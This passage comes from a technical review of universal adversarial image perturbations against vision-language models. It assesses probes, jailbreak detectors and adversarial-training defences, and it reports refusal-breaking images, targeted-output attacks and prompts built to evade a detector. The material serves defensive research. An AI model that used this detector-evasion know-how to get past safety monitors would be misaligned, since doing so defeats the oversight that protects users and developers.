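The 43% detection rate is mostly due to the threshold. When Huang and colleagues lowered it for that test set, detection rose to 87.6%, with about 7% false alarms. The direction still separated the two groups, but the new prompts seem to have shifted both along it. A defender can't correct for this without examples of the new inputs.

These results seem to support a shared direction, but that direction may represent the start of a harmful answer, whatever caused it. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the attacked image produced a harmful answer and the clean one a harmless answer, and they measured the activation just before the answer begins. Measuring the direction on harmful answers that the model gives without any attack would help settle this.

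### What a probe's accuracy shows

NEARSIDE fixes its direction by averaging. A linear probe instead searches for the direction that best separates the examples. Given activations hᵢ with labels yᵢ, 1 for attacked and 0 for clean, the usual probe computes

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]. This penalises confident wrong answers most. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting.

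A probe trained on 200 images with 4,096-dimensional activations can almost always fit any set of labels, including random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task, whose random labels it can learn only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

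For attacked images, one could give each photograph a random label, train the probe on some crops, and test it on other crops of the same photographs. If the probe scored 95% on detecting attacks and 90% on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be weak evidence about how the model represents attacks.

High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. Suppose a layer stores a quantity z twice, as the activation (z, 0.01z), and later layers read only the first coordinate. A probe that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 recovers z perfectly, but changing the activation along the probe's direction doesn't affect the model.

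*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this problem in trained networks. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares recovered the target variable, but interventions along their directions failed, even in a toy transformer where the probe's training data covered every possible input. Penalising large weights mostly solved the problem when the researchers chose the penalty's strength by its effect on interventions. In the example above, such a penalty favours the first coordinate, which needs a weight of 1 instead of 100.

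Multimodal models show the same gap. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were almost perfect at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but intervening along one or sixteen directions had no selective effect in BAGEL.

A layer can influence a model's output even when a probe performs poorly on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, tokens on the objects influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from these object tokens, but the tokens no longer influenced the prediction.

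A detector can use any reliable trace of an attack, even one that doesn't affect the model's output. The steering account requires a direction that does affect the output, as does a defence that works by removing the probe's direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ablated those that mattered to both the probe and the model's output. This flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

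### Shortcuts and unseen attacks

A probe may also learn a difference between datasets instead of the property in its label. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on probes that detect malicious text prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unseen collections of harmful requests. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so high scores there didn't require understanding harm.

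Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After a language model rephrased the requests, the probes in most cases correctly classified over 90% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the typical wording of requests in harmful datasets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same weakness in probes for visual concepts, which often score well while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept.

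A probe for image attacks could also rely on shortcuts, such as the printed text in some of Yin and colleagues' jailbreak images. If the clean photographs were compressed or resized differently, the probe could detect that difference instead of the attack. It might also respond to any kind of noise, so the clean set should include images with random noise of the same size as the attack.

Because a universal perturbation v is the same for every image, it is especially easy to make the mistake of testing a probe on the v it was trained on. The probe then only has to recognise one pattern, and new photographs don't make the test much harder. A fair test needs perturbations that the probe has never seen, ideally from attacks with a different objective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' five nearly perpendicular perturbations for GoogLeNet would work well for this. If a probe trained on the network's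 activations for four of them detected the fifth, that would suggest that different pixel patterns produce a shared internal shift.

### Corrupted activations, correct answers

A detector may correctly flag a perturbed image even when the attack has failed. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 photographs, optimising separate noise for each to make the model write "A coconut." The noise changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They first optimised it against the vision encoder alone, then against the whole model. The word "coconut" appeared in the caption the model generated for 38 photographs. For another 153, the encoder stage did not reach its target loss. The remaining nine passed that stage, but their captions did not mention a coconut.

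To follow the attack through the model, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and ranks every word in the vocabulary. The table gives the attack's average effect on the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 entries. Negative numbers mean the word moved towards the top.

| Photographs | Entering the language model | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded (38) | −5,724 | −3,754 |
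| Attack resisted (50 of the 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

On this evidence, the attack reaches the language model's input in both groups. In the resisted cases, the language model then ranks "coconut" lower than it does for the clean photograph, and the reversal occurs at around layers 15 to 18 of 28. The same kind of shift in the encoder's output can therefore affect the answer differently depending on the picture. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images by a comparable margin and that the language model determines the outcome.

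Their own probe complicates that division. Trained on the average image token entering the language model, it separated successful from resisted attacks with an AUC of 0.858, where guessing would give 0.5. On the clean versions of the same photographs, its AUC was 0.630. Much of the outcome may therefore be detectable before the language model starts. But the researchers defined the two groups partly by a loss computed from the same activations, and caution that this may have inflated the result. The probe also compares successful attacks with resisted ones, not attacked images with clean ones, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for identifying attacked images.

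Once the model had written "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, with and without the attack. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this as a fixed property of the model, but it looks like a measurement problem. We would expect the rank to vary across 200 different pictures, and a simpler explanation is that the image didn't reach this calculation. The layer-by-layer ranks don't depend on this result, but they are also correlational, because the team couldn't run its planned interventions on layers 15 to 18.

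The choice of layer thus affects what a detector can find. A detector at the encoder's output could catch failed attacks as well as successful ones, which a defender would probably want. One near the model's final layers might miss failed attacks, and it could mistake an unusual answer to an unperturbed input for an attack.

### Following refusal through the layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of refusal in a model's activations. It builds a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, set to one for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and zero for the rest. At each layer, it applies the output layer to the last token's activation and takes the cosine between the resulting word scores and this vector. It uses a handful of safe and unsafe prompts to find the layers that respond most to harm (16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6 7B), then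 adds up the cosines over those layers and flags inputs with a high total.

Refusal signals were weaker in jailbreaks than in direct harmful requests, and peaked later, especially when the jailbreak included a generated image. On MM-SafetyBench, which uses printed text and related pictures, HiddenDetect's AUC was 0.997 for LLaVA, 0.991 for CogVLM and 0.910 for Qwen-VL. On images of typed instructions, it was 0.846, 0.823 and 0.764. Jiang and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. HiddenDetect needs no training, but the few unsafe examples used to choose the layers have the same formats as the test attacks, so the attacks weren't really unseen. The safe images came from a separate benchmark of ordinary visual questions, so the detector could be relying on differences between the benchmarks that have nothing to do with safety.

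*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test that included optimised images. Its own detector, LoD, trains a linear probe at every layer to tell safe inputs from plainly harmful ones. A small network then learns to reconstruct the sequences of probe outputs that safe inputs produce, and LoD flags inputs whose sequences the network reconstructs badly. Training uses no attacks. The table compares the AUCs on VAJM, a perturbed image that breaks refusal for many prompts, and on MML, which manipulates the input without optimised noise.

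| Model | VAJM: HiddenDetect / LoD | MML: HiddenDetect / LoD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.968 / 0.996 | 0.327 / 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.857 / 1.000 | 0.570 / 0.925 |
| CogVLM | 0.888 / 0.994 | 0.695 / 0.880 |

HiddenDetect's AUC of 0.327 for MML attacks on LLaVA is worse than chance, because it usually gave the attacks lower scores than safe inputs. VAJM is universal across prompts, so the VAJM test is the closest of these to a test of universal perturbations. However, the attacked inputs also contain harmful requests, and both detectors look for signs of harm. The results don't show that either would detect the same noise beside an innocent question, or an image that makes the model output an advertisement.

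Work on text models uses the refusal direction more directly. JBShield, an earlier detector, scores each prompt along a "toxic" direction at one layer and a "jailbreak" direction at another, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It needs about 30 examples of each attack family. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that it caught almost none of 164 prompts designed to evade it.

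Their replacement, RTV, computes the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B and the last five token positions, giving 15 numbers per prompt. RTV compares these with two clusters, one of harmless requests and one of plainly harmful ones, and flags prompts far from both. The distance accounts for correlations between the cosines. Suppose the cosines at two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt 0.1 above average at both layers is at distance 1.0 from the centre, while one 0.1 above at one layer and 0.1 below at the other is at distance 4.5.

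The 164 prompts that fooled JBShield had cosines near zero at layer 18, between the two clusters, but moved towards the harmful cluster by layer 32. RTV, which had no jailbreaks in its calibration data, detected all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% at 1%. On nine standard attacks, also at 5%, it caught every example of five and 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% of the other four. The lowest rate was on PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, so their activations resemble those of harmless prompts. JBShield caught 77–100%, but it had examples of each attack family to learn from.

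RTV's success suggests that an attack can suppress the refusal direction at one layer without producing a consistent shift through the whole model. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, using text prompts and no images.

### Responses to many prompts

A detector can also work without choosing a direction for the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares an image's CLIP features with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other categories. It reduces the 70 similarities to 43 measurements, including how strongly the image matches each category, whether related prompts give similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network uses these measurements to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

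The tests covered three CLIP-style encoders and three image datasets. When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When it was trained on one standard attack, PGD, its AUC was 0.901 to 0.998 on four others, including one that bends the image instead of adding noise. In the one setting with a reported detection rate, the detector caught 92.9% of PGD attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the category responses alone, it caught 74.1%, and adding the stability measurements raised this to 88.3%.

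The gain from stability is consistent with Liu, Chen and colleagues' finding that small alterations move attacked images' features in a dominant direction. The gain doesn't require that direction to be the same for every image, so the detector could work even where the steering account fails. Simply checking CLIP's confidence in its top class beat the new detector on four of five attacks on one dataset with the ViT-B/16 encoder, but its AUC fell as low as 0.58 on another dataset.

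Attackers who know how a detector works can weaken it. In tests against such attackers, the response-profile detector had a mean AUC of 0.79 on one dataset and 0.84 on another.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far computed a separate attack for each image. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues, Derya and Sunar, or Arokiaraj and colleagues tested a universal perturbation. That leaves untested the most favourable case for a fixed detector, in which the same v is added to thousands of photographs, and a direction estimated from some of them is measured on the others.

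### When attacks are rare

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, but attacks may be very rare in deployment. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and the gate flags 99.5% of attacks and 5.2% of clean answers, as AVERT's did on development data. It will catch 99 or 100 attacks and raise about 52,000 false alarms (0.052 × 999,900), so about 0.2% of the flagged inputs will be attacks.

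The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be real attacks. In the bell-curve example, that would raise the threshold from 1.6σ to 3.7σ, and the detector would catch a fixed shift of 3σ only 24% of the time. Catching 99% of attacks would require a shift of about 6σ. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance at such strict thresholds. RTV had an AUC of 0.995 on the 164 prompts but missed a fifth of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

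Confirming a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence requires testing about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. Derya and Sunar used 200 ordinary prompts, half of them harmful.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag triggers a slower check instead of a refusal. If an independent second check caught every attack the first detector flagged and wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, the 52,000 false alarms would fall to 520, and about one flag in six would be real. This requires the two checks to make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same refusal signal.

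## Can training remove the vulnerability?

In the first paper on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried the simplest defence, which is to train the network on them. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten at random to about half of the images. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that changed the label, because adding it at full size caused more overfitting.

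A new perturbation computed for the retrained network changed its labels on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, with ten new perturbations made for the retrained network, the rate was 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly.

### Why didn't ten perturbations suffice?

In their 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of universal perturbations. If almost any vector in the subspace of shared curved directions can fool a network, training it to resist some of these vectors still leaves it vulnerable to the others.

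Suppose the subspace has 50 perpendicular directions, all equally useful to an attacker, and training neutralises ten of them. A typical vector in the subspace has 40/50 of its squared length along the other 40, so it keeps √(40/50), or 89%, of its length. An attacker who computes a new perturbation can avoid the 11% loss by using only those 40 directions.

This explanation is incomplete. In the example, a second round would leave 30 directions and a fifth would leave none, but the real second round brought no improvement. The subspace may have many more than 50 dimensions. If it had 1,000, neutralising ten would shorten a typical vector by only 0.5%. Retraining may also create new weak directions, or the network may become vulnerable again along the old ones.

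In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) suggest another cause, which is that a network trained on a fixed set of perturbations overfits to that set. It could learn to recognise ten particular patterns and respond to everything else as before.

The 2016 result is weak evidence against a single internal direction in VGG-F. If ten nearly perpendicular pixel patterns all produced the same activation shift, the later layers could have learned to ignore that direction, and new perturbations would have lost most of their effect. The evidence is weak because the network may instead have overfitted, learning to cancel the ten patterns in its first layers without changing how later layers respond to the shift.

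### Perturbations that change during training

Training works much better when the perturbation keeps changing. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for network weights w that solve

min over w of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of the average loss on x + v.

For each batch of images, they adjust the weights to lower the loss, then update v once to raise it. They keep a single v throughout, but in their most effective version each update can move a pixel value by up to ε, so two updates can reverse the whole pattern. Over 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the network can encounter far more than ten perturbations.

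After training, new universal perturbations were computed for each network, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean images | New universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Image-specific attacks, one step each | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Image-specific attacks, seven steps each | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Universal perturbation | 93.5 | 91.8 |
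| Universal perturbation, low-cost version | 93.5 | 86.1 |

Universal adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by less than two points here, and a new perturbation then lowers accuracy by less than two more. The training takes about twice as long as ordinary training, but a faster version avoids nearly all of the extra time by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same calculation.

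Training lowered clean accuracy more on ImageNet. With a pixel limit of 10, it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 3.9% to 42.0% under a new universal perturbation, but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. Training raised the accuracy of ResNet-101, a larger network, from 7.2% to 74.4% under attack.

Training on image-specific attacks also protects against universal ones. Mummadi and colleagues prove that the worst image-specific attack does at least as much damage as the worst universal attack, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all of them. For example, if one perturbation fools the network only on the first of two images and another fools it only on the second, an image-specific attacker can fool it on both, while a universal attacker can fool it on only one. Training against image-specific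 attacks therefore prepares the network for attacks that no universal perturbation can make, and this lowers its accuracy on clean images.

Mummadi and colleagues' own method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. Groups of one give ordinary adversarial training, while larger groups come closer to training against universal perturbations. They measured robustness by searching for the smallest limit on pixel changes at which a newly computed universal perturbation makes a network misclassify 75% of images.

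On CIFAR-10, groups of 64 raised this limit from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy. When accuracy was allowed to fall from 93.25% to 90%, the limit rose to 44.1. Ordinary adversarial training reached a limit about 5 lower at the same accuracy. Both methods beat the 2016 defence and took 189 seconds per pass through the data, compared with its 3,118. On 200 ImageNet classes, the limit rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell by about five points.

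These networks still have universal perturbations, but the perturbations have to be large enough for people to see. This helps substantially against attackers who want to stay hidden.

Making a network more robust to universal perturbations can make it less robust to image-specific ones. Mummadi and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, trying to make it output the labels of a different, fixed scene. The table gives the smallest limit on pixel changes at which they found a successful attack. The true limits could be lower, because a better search might find smaller perturbations that work.

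| Training | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial training | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Without adversarial training, the universal limit was 19.9. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an image-specific perturbation can weaken edges already in the picture, while a universal one can only add new structure because it has to work on unknown pictures. If so, shared training mainly teaches the network to resist added structure. The trade-off may depend on the task and the method, since Shafahi and colleagues found that their universally trained CIFAR-10 networks also resisted image-specific attacks.

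Training on a changing perturbation also protects against new ones. This matters for the steering account because it implies that the set of effective universal perturbations is limited enough for training to cover much of it. A single internal direction would explain this, but so would a subspace with a few hundred dimensions.

### Robust encoders for VLMs

A VLM's developers can apply adversarial training to the vision encoder alone. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to assign the correct ImageNet class to attacked images. This changes the encoder's output in ways that the language model isn't prepared for. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduce FARE, which uses no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, FARE minimises the average over images of

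max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where the limit applies to each pixel value. The output for any slightly altered image z should therefore stay close to the original output for the clean image. FARE needs only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP, and the language model can use the new encoder without retraining.

During training, FARE directly penalizes shifts in the encoder's output activations, whatever their direction. Shrinking these shifts limits both the part shared across images and the part that varies between them, so FARE can succeed whether or not the steering account is true.

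Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with its original encoder and with FARE. With the original encoder, the model's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 on clean images to 1.0 under image-specific attacks with a pixel limit of 4. With FARE trained at that limit, the score fell from 65.0 to 26.3. They also tried to make the model output six chosen texts, using 25 images for each text and a separate 10,000-step attack for each image and encoder. Every attack succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with FARE.

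They tested refusal with images that are universal across prompts. They optimised a new image against each encoder and paired it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests LLaVA answered harmfully.

| Pixel limit | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At limits of 16 and 32, the attack adds at most three harmful answers with the robust encoders, although both were trained with a limit of 4. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might do more damage. The robust encoders don't change the model's tendency to answer harmful requests without an attack.

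*Robust CLIP* does not test perturbations that are universal across images, but *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) does. Its attack uses a pool of up to 64 ordinary encoders to make one perturbation that works on many images and on encoders outside the pool. The table shows the percentage of classification accuracy that the perturbation removes, averaged over eight datasets. The column for ordinary encoders is an average over nine encoders under the strongest version of the attack. The robust encoders were trained with a pixel limit of 2.

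| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Total squared change | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| A patch covering part of the image | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

Training helps a great deal against the kind of perturbation the encoders were trained on, less against noise with a different limit, and not at all against patches. The first row may overstate the benefit, because the attack wasn't optimised again for the robust encoders. The other two rows show real vulnerability, since an attacker with access to those encoders could do at least as well.

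Training that protected the encoder against faint noise did not make patches less effective. If both attacks worked by producing the same activation shift late in the encoder, and training had made the last layers ignore that shift, patches would have become less effective too. So either the two attacks work through different shifts, or training mainly made it harder for faint noise to produce the shift. Measuring both shifts in the original and robust encoders would show which explanation is right.

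### Training the rest of the VLM

Later work extends adversarial training to more of the model and more of its training data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that TeCoA overfits, and uses better text to guide the encoder's training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training both when CLIP is pretrained on images and text and when LLaVA is trained to follow instructions.

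*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares several combinations in LLaVA. The table gives its average caption scores, which measure similarity to human captions, and then the percentage of questions answered correctly. The attacks are image-specific and have a pixel limit of 8.

| Encoder and further training | Clean images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
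| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 54.5 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Original CLIP, then adversarial training within LLaVA | 54.8 / 36.5 | 0 / 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 48.5 | 13.0 / 14.2 |
| Encoder trained adversarially on web images and text | 96.1 / 51.9 | 41.6 / 25.9 |
| The same encoder, then adversarial training within LLaVA | 92.1 / 49.4 | 43.5 / 30.2 |

The web-trained encoder performs better than FARE on both clean and attacked images. The study attributes this to large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text, and to dropping the requirement that the encoder's output match CLIP's. Because of the second change, LLaVA has to be trained to use the new encoder, and a developer can't swap it into a finished model without that training.

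In the second row, training adapted the projector and the language model, but performance collapsed even on clean images. If every attack had added the same vector to the original encoder's output, the projector could probably have learned to discard it. The failure suggests that these attacks cause more varied damage, which isn't surprising since each is made for a single image. Repeating the experiment with one universal perturbation would be more relevant to the steering account. If training only the projector stopped new universal perturbations without hurting clean performance, their effect would have to lie mostly in a part of the encoder's output that the language model doesn't need.

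The study also measured how far the attacks move the image features that enter the language model. The average cosine between attacked and clean features was 0.53 for the original encoder and about 0.95 for the web-trained encoder after further adversarial training. If attacked and clean features have equal length, these cosines correspond to typical shifts of about 97% and 32% of that length. Training therefore makes the shifts smaller, but these cosines don't measure whether the shifts point in the same direction on different images.

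### Changing the geometry

Instead of training on attacks, one can try to change the properties of the network that make attacks possible. The 2017 paper ends by proposing a training penalty that would suppress the shared curved directions. Curvature regularisation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and others introduced in 2019, is a penalty of this general kind. It is based on

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where L is the loss, z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly, and h is a small step. If the loss is flat or changes at a constant rate along z, the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero.

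But this penalty treats each image separately. It would weaken the shared curved directions only if they are also among the most curved directions for individual images. The original tests mainly used image-specific attacks, so they don't show how well the penalty stops newly computed universal perturbations.

Even training that completely flattened a network's decision boundaries would leave some vulnerability, because a network with flat boundaries can still have universal perturbations. It would probably also reduce accuracy, since Jetley and colleagues found that networks use the directions in which the boundaries curve to recognise ordinary photographs.

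Training can instead limit the singular values of the network's layers. A linear layer can multiply the length of an activation shift by at most its largest singular value. Ten consecutive linear layers could lengthen a shift by a factor of up to 58 if each layer's largest singular value is 1.5, but only up to 2.6 if it is 1.1. Real networks also have attention and skip connections, so their bounds are more complicated. Capping singular values limits shifts in every direction, including directions that carry useful information.

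Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest controlling the smallest singular values too, because some attacks seem to move content into directions that the next layer nearly discards. They didn't test this defence. Raising a tiny singular value would let the next layer receive more of that content, but it might also amplify noise that the layer had suppressed, so any test should also measure performance on clean inputs.

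### Training against internal shifts

The methods most relevant to the steering account change activations during training instead of pixels. Latent adversarial training chooses weights that minimise the average over inputs of

max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of the loss when d is added to the activation h(x).

This is easier to compute than a pixel attack because the search starts partway through the network. It may also cover attacks that nobody has yet produced from an actual input. But a new d is computed for each input, so this is the internal equivalent of training on image-specific perturbations.

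Choosing one d for all inputs would train the network against the most damaging steering vector. By the argument Mummadi and colleagues use for pixels, this attack is weaker than one that chooses d separately for each input, so resisting it should reduce performance on clean inputs less. This training would be the natural defence if the steering account is right. If universal perturbations instead shift each image's activations differently, the network could resist every fixed d and still be vulnerable to them.

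Refusal-feature adversarial training ablates the refusal direction from the model's activations during training on harmful requests and rewards the model for refusing anyway. The model must therefore learn to refuse without depending on that direction. An image that breaks refusal only by moving activations against the original direction should then stop working, but one that captures attention or suppresses another part of refusal might still succeed. The method was developed for text attacks, and its success on those wouldn't show which of these mechanisms an image uses.

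A third method, called circuit breakers, trains the model on examples of harmful answers. It pushes the activations on those examples to be roughly perpendicular to their original values, while keeping activations on ordinary text close to theirs. The method aims to interrupt a harmful answer as it forms, whatever caused it. Its inventors reported that a VLM trained this way withstood images optimised to produce harmful content.

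Circuit breakers could achieve that success even if the images don't share a direction. They disrupt the activations that come just before a harmful answer, and attacks that shift activations in unrelated ways may all still lead to those activations. The method offers no obvious protection against a perturbation that makes a model misdescribe a photograph or recommend a website, because neither answer resembles the harmful examples.

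### What would a direct test look like?

The steering account predicts that training a network to ignore one direction will protect it on many inputs. The expected protection increases with the shared fraction. If a perturbation's shifts have a shared fraction of 0.9 at some layer, ignoring the direction of the mean shift at that layer leaves at most √0.1, or 32%, of the typical shift. At a shared fraction of 0.2, up to 89% remains.

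This applies only to the perturbation used to find the direction, and the attacker can compute another. If the new perturbation also fails, the network had few other directions an attacker could use. If it succeeds by shifting activations along a different direction, training has not removed the vulnerability. The subspace of usable directions is larger than the part training covered, as in the 50-direction example.

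None of these training studies tested this prediction directly. Mummadi et al. and Shafahi et al. computed new universal perturbations after training but didn't measure activation shifts. Schlarmann et al. trained against shifts at the encoder's output but didn't separate the shared part of those shifts from the rest. The internal methods come closer to a direct test, but their usual tests don't use perturbations that are universal across images.

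In a direct test, researchers could first measure the mean shift that a universal perturbation causes in a VLM's activations at one layer. They would then freeze everything up to that layer and train the later layers to give correct answers when they add this shift vector to clean activations. Freezing the early layers would prevent the network from learning to filter out the pixel pattern itself. A second copy of the model would get the same training with a random vector of equal length.

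The experiment would then test both copies against the original perturbation, several nearly perpendicular ones made for the original model, and new ones optimised against the trained copy. If the first copy resisted all of them and the second didn't, this would be strong evidence that universal perturbations share one internal direction. If the first copy resisted only the original perturbation, a defender would need to repeat the training with each new mean shift. The number of rounds before new attacks failed would give a rough estimate of how many directions the attacks can use.
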